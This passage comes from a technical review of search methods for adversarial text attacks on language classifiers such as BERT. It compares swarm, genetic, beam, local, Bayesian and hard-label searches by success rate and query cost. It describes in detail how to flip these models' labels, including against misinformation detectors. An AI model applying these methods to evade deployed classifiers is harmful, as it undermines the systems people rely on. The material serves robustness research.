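TextAttack's reimplementation agrees in direction with the printed formula because it contains two reversals that cancel. First, the signs are reversed, so a matching word contributes −3 and a differing word +3. In the example, the velocity becomes 3.25 and the probability 0.96. Second, the texts are swapped in the call to the function that moves a particle, which a user quotes in a question on GitHub. The function starts from the first text it receives and copies words from the second, and the call passes the best text first and the particle second. The 0.96 is therefore the probability that the particle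 keeps "movie".

The order of the texts also matters when a move repeatedly violates the constraints, because the function then stops retrying and returns its first text. In the quoted call, the first text is the best text, so the particle becomes identical to it, although a comment in the code describes this case as not moving.

TextAttack's mutation tests every permitted substitute at every position, finds the best one for each word, and draws a word with probability proportional to the gain in score. For a 20-word text with five substitutes per word, one such mutation needs up to 100 queries, as many as a full step of greedy search. If 60 particles all mutated in all 20 iterations, they would need up to 120,000. These counts help explain why Roth and colleagues summarise the 2020 benchmark as finding the swarm reliably good but inefficient in queries.

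### When the texts become alike

A population can get stuck, just as a single text can, if its members become too similar. Selecting texts by fitness tends to make them more similar. If the A-B-C example starts with equal numbers of A, B and C, and each generation only copies texts in proportion to their scores, A's share rises from 33 percent to 46 percent after one generation, 59 percent after two and 98 percent after ten. Once every text is A, crossover can produce only A, and all 60 texts are at the same local optimum that greedy search reaches.

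Carrying the best text into each new generation adds to the pressure, because that text remains available as a parent until another text scores higher. Mutation counteracts this pressure by introducing changes that no parent has.

Particle swarms can also get stuck, because a move only copies words from the individual and global best texts, and a particle that already matches both cannot move this way. In a continuous swarm, inertia can carry a particle past the best point, but in Zang and colleagues' version the velocity is only a probability of copying, so inertia cannot introduce a word that neither best text contains. High early inertia and a low initial probability of moving towards the global best keep the texts different for longer. Once the texts become alike, new words can come only from mutation.

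When no available change raises the score, TextAttack's mutation counts every gain as zero and picks among the words with equal probability. From A, it can therefore add B or C even though either lowers the score. The search keeps A stored as the best text, so A isn't lost when the particle moves away.

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2023) argue in *LEAP* that the earlier swarm attack is prone to local optima because its initial velocities favour a local search. To make the population more diverse, they draw these velocities from a Lévy flight, a random walk that mixes many short steps with occasional long jumps. They also adjust the inertia during the search and use a greedy mutation. Across three victim models and three datasets, LEAP succeeded 79.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.0 percent for the earlier swarm attack.

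That result only weakly supports the idea that long jumps help, because TextAttack's version of LEAP discards any velocity outside the range from −3 to 3, which removes the longest jumps. Its mutation is also greedy, always taking the best one-word change in the whole text, whereas the earlier swarm drew one at random. LEAP did better with less randomness in one of its main steps, although several other things also changed. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) keeps the swarm but lowers the inertia slowly at first and quickly near the end, which prolongs the early exploration.

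### The same substitutes, different searches

Zang and colleagues changed both the source of substitutes and the search method. To separate the two effects, they combined three sources of substitutes with three searches: the genetic algorithm, the particle swarm and PWWS's word ranking, which they call greedy. They attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. For each dataset they used 1,000 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words, and they discarded any result with more than a quarter of its words changed.

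The success rates with substitutes from WordNet and HowNet were:

| Victim model and texts | WordNet: ranking | WordNet: genetic | WordNet: swarm | HowNet: ranking | HowNet: swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, film reviews (IMDB) | 87.2% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| BiLSTM, short reviews (SST-2) | 73.3% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 87.7% | 93.8% |
| BiLSTM, sentence pairs | 57.7% | 51.4% | 61.8% | 70.4% | 73.4% |
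| BERT, film reviews (IMDB) | 73.0% | 92.9% | 96.2% | 80.5% | 98.7% |
| BERT, short reviews (SST-2) | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 52.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 66.3% | 78.9% |

The table leaves out the genetic algorithm with HowNet because the published row is probably a copying error. Its six success rates are identical to those of the swarm with word-embedding substitutes, although the two combinations have different modification rates elsewhere in the paper. The error is more likely to be in the HowNet row because, if that row were correct, the genetic algorithm would have done worse with HowNet than with WordNet in three of the six tests, even though HowNet offered about four times as many substitutes.

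The swarm beats word ranking in all 12 comparisons in the table. Both methods use the same substitutes in each comparison, so this is much better evidence for population-based search than a comparison of complete attacks. The swarm's lead is largest on film reviews against BERT, at 23 percentage points with WordNet. The genetic algorithm beats word ranking in all three tests against BERT, but it is level or behind on the shorter texts against BiLSTM.

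The choice of substitute words mattered about as much as the search method. Averaged over the six tests, ranking with WordNet substitutes succeeded 68.1 percent of the time. Replacing the ranking with a swarm raised this to 79.9 percent, while keeping the ranking and switching to HowNet raised it to 79.2 percent. An attacker could therefore get nearly the same improvement from a longer list of substitutes, without random search.

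The comparison also has no limit on queries, and Zang and colleagues report no query counts. For a 17-word review with three substitutes per word, PWWS makes at most about 85 queries before it runs out of substitutions to test. A swarm of 60 particles, each testing one new text in each of 20 iterations, makes 1,200 queries, plus any extra ones for mutation. The experiment therefore shows that a large search with a population finds adversarial texts that a small ranking search misses, but not whether the swarm gains from its random draws, from keeping many texts, or simply from trying more of them. Zang and colleagues did vary the population size and number of iterations for the two population-based searches, and the swarm beat the genetic algorithm at every setting, especially when both numbers were small.

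When both used WordNet, PWWS's successful attacks changed a smaller share of the words than the swarm's in five of the six tests. Against BERT on short reviews, PWWS changed 8.5 percent of the words on average and the swarm changed 9.2 percent. But each average covers only the texts on which that attack succeeded. The swarm also succeeded on reviews where PWWS failed, and those reviews probably needed more changes.

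Zang and colleagues also asked people to label altered short reviews. For the swarm with HowNet substitutes, 72.0 percent of successful attacks on BERT kept the original opinion, compared with 66.5 percent for PWWS with WordNet, but the difference was not statistically significant. People labeled unaltered reviews correctly 90.0 percent of the time, so both attacks changed the opinion in a fair number of their successes.

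A longer list of substitutes can make successful attacks less likely to preserve a text's meaning. When Zang and colleagues loosened the genetic algorithm's limits on embedding neighbours, its success rate against BERT on short reviews rose from 66.2 to 83.5 percent, but the share of successes that kept the review's opinion fell from 74.5 to 56.5 percent. Multiplying the two rates puts the share of attacks that both succeeded and kept the opinion at about 49 percent before the change and 47 percent after, so the whole gain may have come from texts whose meaning had changed.

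### Population searches in 2025 and 2026

A newer comparison of the two kinds of search comes from attacks on explanations of classifier decisions. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a decision by deleting random words from the text, recording the classifier's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. It returns a list of words ordered by their weight in the decision. An attacker can try to change this list without changing the label, which would show that the explanation is unreliable.

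*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compared a word-ranking search with a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 10 texts and ran for 10 generations. The tests used tweets, which averaged 11 words, and descriptions of medical symptoms, which averaged 29. An attack succeeded when the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to a set threshold. Nine similarity measures and four thresholds gave 36 comparisons per dataset.

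The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in 40 of the 72 comparisons and the ranking search in 14, and they tied in 18. The genetic algorithm's largest leads were on the symptom descriptions. It succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the ranking search, with a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and a threshold of 30 percent. The ranking search led by 65 to 50 percent with the Jaccard index, which ignores the order of the words, and a threshold of 40 percent.

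The samples are very small. Burger and Walter describe 20 texts per dataset, but the success rates on the tweets are consistent with 17 texts for the genetic algorithm and 20 for the ranking search. On the symptom descriptions, they are consistent with 20 and 23, respectively. The two searches may therefore have attacked different sets of texts, and a single text can account for a lead of five or six points. The 72 comparisons are also far from independent because they reuse the same few texts.

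The genetic algorithm sometimes needed fewer changes than the ranking search. In one description of headaches, it reached the threshold by changing 8.3 percent of the words, while the ranking search changed 14.5 percent. But on average the two searches changed similar shares of the words when they succeeded, and the genetic algorithm took about 250 percent more time per text. Its mutation step tests replacements one after another and keeps the best, which means much of its work is ordinary local search.

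For attacks on the label itself, Singh and colleagues' GAversary is a genetic algorithm from 2026 that uses the victim model's output scores. It starts with five random mutations per text instead of one. To find substitutes, it hides a word and looks for embeddings that suit the four words on either side, then keeps the one that moves the victim's score furthest. Singh and colleagues compared it with A2T, which ranks words, and BAE, which takes substitutes from BERT. The results against a BERT classifier were:

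| Attack | Short reviews: accuracy left | Words changed | Queries | News items: accuracy left | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – | 95.1% | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary lowers accuracy most, but the table doesn't show that the genetic algorithm is the reason. GAversary takes its substitutes from a different source and doesn't constrain their part of speech or similarity in meaning, so it has a larger search space. It also changes many more words. In one news item it replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which keeps the topic but changes the facts.

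The query counts also cast doubt on how much evolution took place. The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Even 20 texts with five mutations each require 100 mutations, and each mutation must query the victim to choose a substitute. Yet GAversary averaged only 92 queries per short review against a convolutional network. Either the count omits the queries made during mutation, or many attacks succeeded while the algorithm was still building its first population. In the second case, those attacks succeeded by replacing randomly chosen words with greedily chosen substitutes, before the algorithm had selected a parent or combined two texts.

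## Deterministic ways out of a local optimum

Random attacks usually differ from word ranking in more than their use of chance. Many can undo a change, and some keep many texts at once. Several deterministic searches do the same, which makes them a test of whether determinism itself traps a search in a local optimum.

### Beam search

Greedy search carries one text from each step to the next, while beam search carries several. The number it carries, b, is the beam width. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, the search runs as follows:

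1. Score every text that differs from the original by one substitution.
2. Keep the b texts with the highest scores.
3. Make every possible further substitution in each of those b texts and score the results.
4. Keep the best b of the new texts and go back to step 3, until the label flips or no words are left to change.

With b = 1, this is greedy search. No word can change twice, so the search cannot undo anything.

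On the A-B-C example, a beam search of width two scores the original and the three one-word changes, then keeps A at 0.30 and B at 0.20. Adding a second change to each gives three new texts: A and B, A and C, and B and C. Changing B and C flips the label, and the search reaches that text because it kept B, which greedy search discards. It scores seven texts in total, including the original, and makes no random choices.

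Seven texts is almost the whole search space of eight, so the example says little about efficiency. The general cost follows from the procedure. With W words and T substitutes per word, the first step takes WT queries. After j changes, each of the b texts has W − j unchanged words, so the next step takes bT(W − j). If the search runs until every word has changed, the total is

WT + bT × W(W − 1)/2,

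which is of order bW²T. For a 20-word text with five substitutes per word, a beam of width eight needs up to 860 queries to change two words, compared with 195 for greedy search. For 15 changes in a 150-word text, the figures are 80,550 and 10,725. The real numbers are somewhat lower because different texts in the beam often lead to the same new text, which needs only one query.

A wider beam does not guarantee success. If two other words in the example each scored 0.25 when changed alone, B would rank fourth after the first step, and a beam of width two or three would drop it. A beam can also fill up with near copies. If A had five good substitutes, all five versions could rank above B and push it out of the beam.

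### Beam search along a ranking

Combining the beam with word ranking takes fewer queries. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) goes through the words in TextFooler's order of importance and tries the substitutes for one word at a time in every text the beam holds. This takes at most about W + bWT queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Before choosing the best b texts, the attack adds the previous step's texts to the new ones, so a text can stay in the beam with the current word unchanged.

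The fixed order can still make beam search miss a successful attack. Suppose the words are ranked A, B, C, and the successful attack changes only B and C. After the second word, a beam of width two keeps the candidate that changes A and the one that changes both A and B. It drops the candidate that changes only B, so it never reaches B and C. A beam of width three keeps that candidate and finds the attack.

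Zhu and colleagues varied the width in attacks on a BERT classifier of short film reviews:

| Beam width | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 15.5% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 15.3% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 313 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 516 |

Keeping ten texts instead of one removed about a third of the failures, so some of them did come from keeping too few, but it took five times as many queries. A larger set of substitutes removed more failures with far fewer extra queries. Adding BERT's suggestions to neighbours in an embedding space raised the success rate from 89.0 to 95.3 percent and the average number of queries from 101 to 140. The embedding-only figures match the results for width one, so this comparison apparently used no beam. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless credit their attack's lead over earlier ones mainly to beam search.

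*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* extends the attack so that it can also delete words. One test uses 30 passages from a propaganda dataset and a RoBERTa victim model that had already been trained on adversarial texts. With a beam width of 10, the attack succeeded on 93 percent of the passages, using 531 queries on average. With a width of 20, it succeeded on all of them, using 1,334. Increasing the width to 100 raised the number of queries to 16,500 and brought the altered texts only slightly closer in meaning to the originals. The number of queries rises so fast because the test increased the number of substitutes per word along with the width, and the queries needed at each step grow with the product of the two.

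Human judges, however, found that only 7 percent of a sample of attacked texts kept their original meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The sample came mostly from attacks on the same RoBERTa model, this time on fact-checking texts. One attack turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The substitutes come from a language model that fills in a blank, and they do not have to mean the same as the words they replace. Searching these substitutes better finds more texts that flip the label, but many of them are not valid adversarial texts.

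### Local search

The local search by Liu and colleagues keeps only one text but can revise it. At each step, it scores every insertion, deletion and exchange and moves to the text with the highest score. When no move raises the score, it tests the complement, the text made from all the substitutes it left out, and returns whichever of the two scores higher. In an attack, it also stops as soon as the label flips.

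Each step takes about as many queries as there are substitutes in the search space, or WT. To limit the number of steps, Liu and colleagues suggest requiring each move to raise the score by more than some small amount ε. The score cannot rise by more than 1 in total, so the search takes at most about 1/ε steps and WT/ε queries. For a 20-word text with five substitutes per word and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries. With this requirement, the final text may not be an exact local optimum, since a neighbour could still score higher by up to ε.

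Undoing a change helps when a search has gone past a good text. In the A-B-C example, this happened to the ranking search that had to change every word.

When local search starts from the original text, though, it stops at A and succeeds only because of the final check, which tries the complement of A. That complement, B and C, flips the label after seven texts have been scored, the same number as beam search needed.

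Taking the complement escapes the local optimum here only because the example is small. Suppose the text has a fourth word with two substitutes, neither of which affects the score. The search still stops at A, but A's complement is no longer a possible text. The beam of width two would still succeed. Even if each word has only one substitute, the complement is rarely useful in a longer text. If a local optimum changes two of 20 words, its complement changes the other 18, or 90 percent, far above the 25 percent limit that Liu and colleagues set in their experiments.

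### Local search against other searches

Those experiments are unusually large, covering five tasks, eight datasets and 26 victim models, with about 76,000 inputs. Liu and colleagues replaced the search in five published attacks with local search and kept each attack's substitutes and constraints, so any difference in success comes from the search. They used every correctly classified test input of 10 to 100 words, because very short texts may have no adversarial version and very long ones are too easy to attack.

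Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 comparisons. Some of the results against ranking and genetic searches were:

| Original search | Victim model and texts | Original: success | Original: queries | Local search: success | Local search: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's ranking | BERT, short film reviews | 78.6% | 128 | 92.9% | 614 |
| TextFooler's ranking | BERT, sentence pairs | 88.9% | 69 | 95.9% | 279 |
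| PWWS's ranking | BiLSTM, film reviews (IMDB) | 87.8% | 153 | 92.3% | 579 |
| PWWS's ranking | Character-level network, news items | 74.3% | 75 | 82.6% | 165 |
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM, film reviews (IMDB) | 94.6% | 2,257 | 99.3% | 665 |
| Genetic algorithm | Small network, sentence pairs | 33.8% | 2,989 | 42.8% | 128 |

The genetic algorithm chooses at random and keeps 60 texts, yet it did worse than a deterministic search that kept one, and it used more queries. Randomness and a population therefore don't guarantee that a search will avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. *LBA* likewise criticizes an earlier genetic attack on models that return only a label for easily falling into local optima.

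Liu and colleagues also ran plain greedy search in the six comparisons with the particle swarm. These results bear most directly on local optima, because all three searches used the same HowNet substitutes:

| Victim model and texts | Swarm: success | Swarm: queries | Greedy: success | Greedy: queries | Local search: success | Local search: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, film reviews (IMDB) | 99.8% | 3,613 | 99.8% | 2,103 | 99.9% | 2,220 |
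| BERT, film reviews (IMDB) | 94.8% | 5,375 | 91.2% | 3,967 | 94.2% | 4,332 |
| BiLSTM, short reviews (SST-2) | 93.7% | 1,269 | 93.6% | 257 | 94.1% | 295 |
| BERT, short reviews (SST-2) | 89.4% | 1,642 | 88.7% | 266 | 89.6% | 344 |
| BiLSTM, sentence pairs | 72.8% | 2,931 | 74.5% | 173 | 74.7% | 246 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 76.4% | 2,151 | 75.8% | 174 | 76.4% | 233 |

Greedy search comes within one percentage point of the swarm in four rows and beats it in another. If greedy search often stopped at local optima below the threshold when a successful text existed elsewhere, the swarm should have found many more of those texts, especially since it used up to 17 times as many queries. The gap is noticeable only for the film reviews with BERT, where it is 3.6 points, and deterministic local search closes most of it.

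The ability to undo changes also adds little. Local search beats greedy search in every row, but by less than one point in five of the six. Its lead over word ranking is much larger, from 2.8 to 14.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not run plain greedy search in those comparisons, but since it performs almost as well as local search elsewhere, most of the lead probably comes from something both methods do, which is to score every position again after each change. On this evidence, ranking searches fail mainly because they fix too early the order in which words will be changed.

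Liu and colleagues write that local search cut the number of queries by an order of magnitude in six of the eight comparisons with population-based searches, but their own figures show a tenfold cut in only two and a ninefold cut in a third. In the other five, the number of queries fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 4.8. The altered texts were of similar quality. When volunteers labelled 100 altered short reviews from each search, 78 percent of those from local search and 79 percent of those from the swarm search kept their original sentiment.

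Over ten runs, the swarm's success rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.44 percentage points. The attack may have succeeded on an individual text in one run and failed in another, but an attacker with thousands of texts would have gained almost nothing from a lucky run.

### Three separate remedies

Undoing a choice, keeping several candidates and drawing at random are separate remedies, and a search can use any of them without the others:

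| Search | Can undo a change | Keeps several texts | Draws at random | Result on the A-B-C example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search that keeps only improvements | No | No | No | Stops at A |
| One pass through the words in random order | No | No | Yes | Succeeds one time in three |
| Beam search of width two | No | Yes | No | Succeeds |
| Local search without its final check | Yes | No | No | Stops at A |
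| Metropolis-Hastings search | Yes | No | Yes | Succeeds if it runs long enough |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably succeeds |

The first row differs from each of the last two in at least two ways, so comparing them cannot show that randomness made the difference. The Metropolis-Hastings search succeeds where local search fails because it sometimes accepts a worse text, and a deterministic rule can do that too.

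*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes an attack with a deterministic rule for leaving a local optimum. The attack targets models that process program code, and it works by renaming identifiers, which are the names of variables and functions. At each step, it tries every candidate name for every identifier it has not yet changed and makes the best change, even if the result is worse than before. It stops after a set number of consecutive steps without improvement and returns the best version it found.

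In the A-B-C example, this rule would take the search past A, but not to B and C. If the rule tolerates at least two bad steps, the search adds C to A (0.29) and then adds B (0.40). It can go no further because it never undoes a change. Accepting worse texts is therefore of limited use when a search cannot undo its first choice.

A deterministic search can combine the two by always moving to the best neighbour it has not yet visited, even if the score does not rise, and by allowing words to be restored. It goes from A to A and C, then to all three changes, and then restores A, which flips the label. This is a simple form of tabu search, a standard method in optimisation. It scores all eight texts, so in this example it needs no fewer evaluations than trying every text, but it leaves the local optimum without using randomness.

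Random search is easier to retry because each run is a new attempt, whereas a deterministic search repeats itself unless the attacker changes its starting text, its word order or another setting. On the A-B-C example, three independent passes in random order would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

### Learning a model of the score

The searches described so far choose their next text by fixed rules or by chance, but an attacker can also use the answers to earlier queries to predict which texts are worth trying. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) does this with Bayesian optimisation. Its attack fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for each untested text and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

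The predictions rest on a measure of similarity between texts. For each position i where two texts have different words, the measure shrinks by a factor of

exp(−1/β_i),

where the attack estimates β_i from the scores it has seen. At β = 1, a different word cuts the similarity to 37 percent of what it was, and at β = 10 only to 90 percent. A small β therefore marks a word that matters to the victim model. The attack estimates these values again as results come in, whereas a ranking search measures importance once.

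The attack chooses which text to query by expected improvement, the average amount by which a text would beat the best score so far, counting anything worse as zero. Suppose the best score is 0.30. A text that will certainly score 0.32 has an expected improvement of 0.02. One that is equally likely to score 0.10 or 0.50 has an expected improvement of 0.10, so the attack tries it first, even though its average score is lower.

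The full procedure divides the text into blocks of 40 words and starts with the most important block. It queries some random combinations of substitutes within the block and fits the model. It then considers texts one word away from the best text so far, takes the 100 most promising and queries four that differ from one another. It repeats this step until the block's budget runs out, then moves to the next block. It can return to a word and change it again. Once the label flips, a second stage looks for a successful text with fewer changes.

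*Chatter Attack* (2026) also uses Bayesian optimisation, but to search for text that makes a large language model use more computing resources when placed in front of a prompt. It measures similarity in a way suited to discrete tokens, the pieces of text that such models read, and needs no access to the model's gradients.

Lee and colleagues gave their attack the same substitutes as each search they compared it with. Against BERT, the results were:

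| Original search | Texts | Original: success | Original: queries | Bayesian: success | Bayesian: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | News items | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| PWWS | Short film reviews | 82.0% | 143 | 88.3% | 94 |
| TextFooler | News items | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| TextFooler | Short film reviews | 89.2% | 115 | 95.7% | 67 |
| Particle swarm | News items | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |
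| Particle swarm | Short film reviews | 90.9% | 6,299 | 90.9% | 403 |

Local search beat the ranking searches by using more queries, but the Bayesian attack beat them with fewer. On short reviews, the Bayesian attack had exactly the same success rate as the swarm, as it did with two other victim models. Searches this different are unlikely to get stuck equally often, so most of the reviews on which they failed probably had no successful text in the search space.

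Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of ranking searches to the rule that each word changes at most once. Their attack drops that rule, but it also learns from earlier queries and draws random texts, and they did not test these features separately. The learned model alone cannot get the attack out of a local optimum, because it is used only to choose among texts one word away from the best one so far. In the A-B-C example, every text one word away from A scores lower than A, so the attack escapes only if one of its random texts happens to combine B and C or all three changes.

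A test on proteins suggests that these random combinations make a large share of the attack's early changes. Lee and colleagues attacked a classifier of enzymes by replacing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. With blocks of 80 units, the first stage succeeded every time, after an average of 57 queries, and changed 25.1 percent of the units, or about 100 in a protein of average length (411 units). One change per query could not have produced that many in 57 queries, so many must have come from the random combinations. The second stage then cut the changes to 2.6 percent of the units and brought the total to 403 queries.

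This attack quickly makes many random changes at once, then uses a more careful search to remove most of them. A deterministic attack could also start from a heavily altered text and work backwards. Lee and colleagues get some variety without chance by querying four dissimilar texts at a time. Compared with querying the four most promising texts, this raised the success rate on news items from 74.3 to 83.2 percent against an LSTM, but only from 75.9 to 77.4 percent against BERT.

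## Search when only the label is visible

The searches described so far compare texts by the victim model's probabilities. A hard-label attack receives only the predicted label, so a change that takes a review from 99 to 51 percent positive looks the same as one that does nothing. In the A-B-C example, the model gives the true label to the original text and to all three texts with one word changed. Of the eight possible texts, only the one with B and C changed gets a wrong label, and the labels of the other seven don't indicate which one it is.

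If the score is only whether the label is wrong, the original text is usually a local optimum, because no neighbour scores higher. Greedy search then has no basis for choosing one word over another. Random acceptance doesn't help much either. When texts have equal scores and proposals are symmetric, the Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts every proposal, so the search becomes a random walk.

An attacker learns more from the labels once the model misclassifies the text. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that substitutions in an ordinary text rarely change the label, while substitutions in an adversarial text often change it back. If a substitution restores the true label, the replaced word was helping to fool the model. Most hard-label attacks therefore start with a misclassified text and work back towards the original.

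### What a local optimum is now

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, look for the text x′ that maximises

Sim(x, x′) + δ(x′),

where Sim is the similarity in meaning to the original text x, and δ is 0 if the victim model gives a wrong label and −∞ if it gives the true one. The attacker can compute similarity without querying the victim. A query only establishes whether a text is allowed.

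When only the label is visible, a local optimum is a successful adversarial text that no single change can bring closer to the original without also bringing back the true label. Suppose the label flips if A and B are both changed, or if C, D and E are all changed, and the attack starts with all five changed. If the search restores A first, it can then restore only B, so it ends with three changes. If it restores C first, it can also restore D and E, so it ends with only A and B changed.

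The text with three changes is a local optimum even if the search can swap one changed word for another. To reach the text with two changes, the search would have to change A and B again, which temporarily makes the text worse. But a deterministic search that happened to restore C first would avoid this problem.

An attack that gets stuck in this way has still succeeded, so its success rate depends mainly on the random start. *LimeAttack* (2023) argues that a random start limits both the success rate and the quality of the final text, so it starts from the original text instead.

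A random start can succeed with very few queries. In tests by Guo and colleagues, hard-label attacks fooled BERT on 90.7 percent of short film reviews with at most 50 queries each. TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities, succeeded on 13.7 percent with the same limit, because it uses a large share of its queries to rank the words.

If the attack may change only a limited share of the words, a search that gets stuck with too many changes counts as a failure. The quality of the search therefore affects the success rate again.

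### The genetic attack and its successors

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues has three steps:

1. Choose 30 percent of the words at random and replace them one at a time with random synonyms until the label changes. If it never does, the attack fails.
2. Test the effect of restoring each replaced word by itself. Sort the restorations that keep the wrong label by the similarity of the resulting text, then make them in that order until one brings back the true label.
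3. Improve the text with a genetic algorithm that uses similarity as its fitness. A mutation restores a word if the label stays wrong, and otherwise looks for a synonym that brings the text closer to the original.

Maheshwary and colleagues tested the second and third steps separately against BERT. The share of words changed was:

| Steps used | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
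|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| Start and restoring words | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Start and genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Restoring words in a fixed order removes most of the unnecessary changes. The genetic algorithm removes more, but its mutations also restore words, so the gain doesn't come only from combining texts.

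Maheshwary and colleagues say that without the second step, the genetic algorithm usually converges to a local optimum because the search space is too large. They also found that the algorithm ran at least five times slower without that step. Since they limited it to 100 generations, it may have stopped before it reached any local optimum.

Later attacks were designed to avoid the queries that a population needs. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) keeps one text and represents its changes as a matrix of shifts in an embedding space, which it adjusts to raise similarity and reduce the number of changed words. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is also gradient-based. It moves the text close to the boundary between labels, estimates a useful direction from random samples and searches for words in that direction.

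*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) revisits the order in which an attack restores the original words. Earlier attacks calculated the similarity gain from each restoration once per round, although restoring one word changes the gains from restoring the others. HQA-Attack recalculates these gains after each restoration, much as greedy search does after each change. If ten words were changed, restoring them all takes between 10 and 55 queries.

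HQA-Attack then looks for better synonyms for the words it could not restore. It tries five random synonyms, keeps the best one that still fools the model, and uses word embeddings to estimate which other synonym might be closer to the original meaning. If three attempts to improve a text fail, the attack returns to a randomly chosen text from three or four steps earlier. This can get it out of a local optimum, but the published tests do not measure the effect of this step separately.

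HQA-Attack changes far fewer words when it restores original ones. Against a small convolutional network, with 1,000 queries per long film review, it changed 3.3 percent of the words with the restoring step and 17.2 percent without it. When it restored words but picked the remaining synonyms at random, it changed only 3.9 percent.

### TextHacker and HyGloadAttack

TextHacker combines local search with a small population and learns from label changes which words matter. If it swaps one replacement for another and the text still fools the model, the new word gains 0.5 points and the old word loses 1. The position loses 0.5 points, which makes the search more likely to revise or restore the word there later. If the swap brings back the true label, TextHacker reverses these gains and losses.

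Each local step chooses up to five changed words, favouring positions with low weights, and replaces each with the original word or another synonym. The search accepts any result that still fools the model, even if it is no closer to the original text. To escape local optima, it also mixes pairs of texts, using the weights to choose between their words. This can bring back a change that the search had already undone in one of the texts.

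Yu and colleagues tested these parts on long film reviews with BERT and 2,000 queries. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than a quarter of the words:

| Version | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full TextHacker | 81.5% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary crossover instead of weighted mixing | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| Random synonyms in the local step | 80.2% | 5.3% |
| No learned weights | 79.6% | 6.2% |

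Using the weights to choose words nearly halves the number of changes. The method of mixing texts matters much less, although the table includes no test without mixing. In a separate test, a population of one text changed a high share of the words, and a population of four did best. A population of 30 changed 4.7 percent of the words, because each generation took so many queries that few generations fit within the query budget.

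*SGFL-Attack* also learns from label changes caused by replacing words, and it records earlier queries to avoid submitting the same text twice. The record saves queries in any search that revisits texts, whether random or deterministic.

*HyGloadAttack* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines several optimisation methods. Liang and colleagues, who later compared it with their own attack, say it is meant to mitigate local optima. In their tests with 100 queries per short film review, HyGloadAttack succeeded 41.3 percent of the time against BERT, compared with 38.5 percent for TextHacker and 37.6 percent for LeapAttack. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it succeeded 26.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for TextHacker. These results do not show a consistent benefit from targeting local optima, but 100 queries give a search little opportunity to reach a local optimum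 and escape it.

### LBA: sampling before querying

Guo and colleagues argue that earlier hard-label attacks lock in each position, so fewer combinations remain as the search continues. In the five-word example, a search that has restored A and B can no longer use them. The criticism applies more to attacks that refine a single text than to TextHacker, which can recover a lost change from another text in its population.

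Their attack, LBA, runs as follows:

1. Create an adversarial text by random substitution and restore some of the original words.
2. Choose at random one of the positions where this initial text differs from the original, and propose a random synonym there.
3. Calculate an acceptance rate α for the proposal, without querying the victim model.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and a set limit β. If α is larger, accept the proposal and query it. Otherwise, discard it.
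5. If the query returns a wrong label, restore any original words that are not needed to keep it wrong. Update the record of which positions lead to wrong labels and return to step 2.

The fourth step is the main innovation. In Fraud's Bargain Attack and Reversible Jump Attack, even a rejected proposal takes a query. LBA uses the answers to earlier queries to estimate whether a proposal is promising, so it can reject one without a new query.

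Its target function is

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x).

A estimates how likely the latest change is to keep the label wrong. LBA counts how often each position j was changed in the adversarial texts it has found, then applies a softmax to the counts. A position changed three more times than another gets about 20 (e³) times the weight, so a few early successes can steer the search strongly towards the same positions.

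Q measures the quality of the text:

Q = 0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × reduction in changed words + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × perplexity term.

The grammar term is 0 if the proposal adds grammatical errors to the current text and 1 otherwise. The published perplexity term is 0 when the proposal is as fluent as the original text and 1 when it is as awkward as the initial adversarial text. Adding this term with a positive weight rewards awkward texts, so the formula probably has a sign error or the program differs from it.

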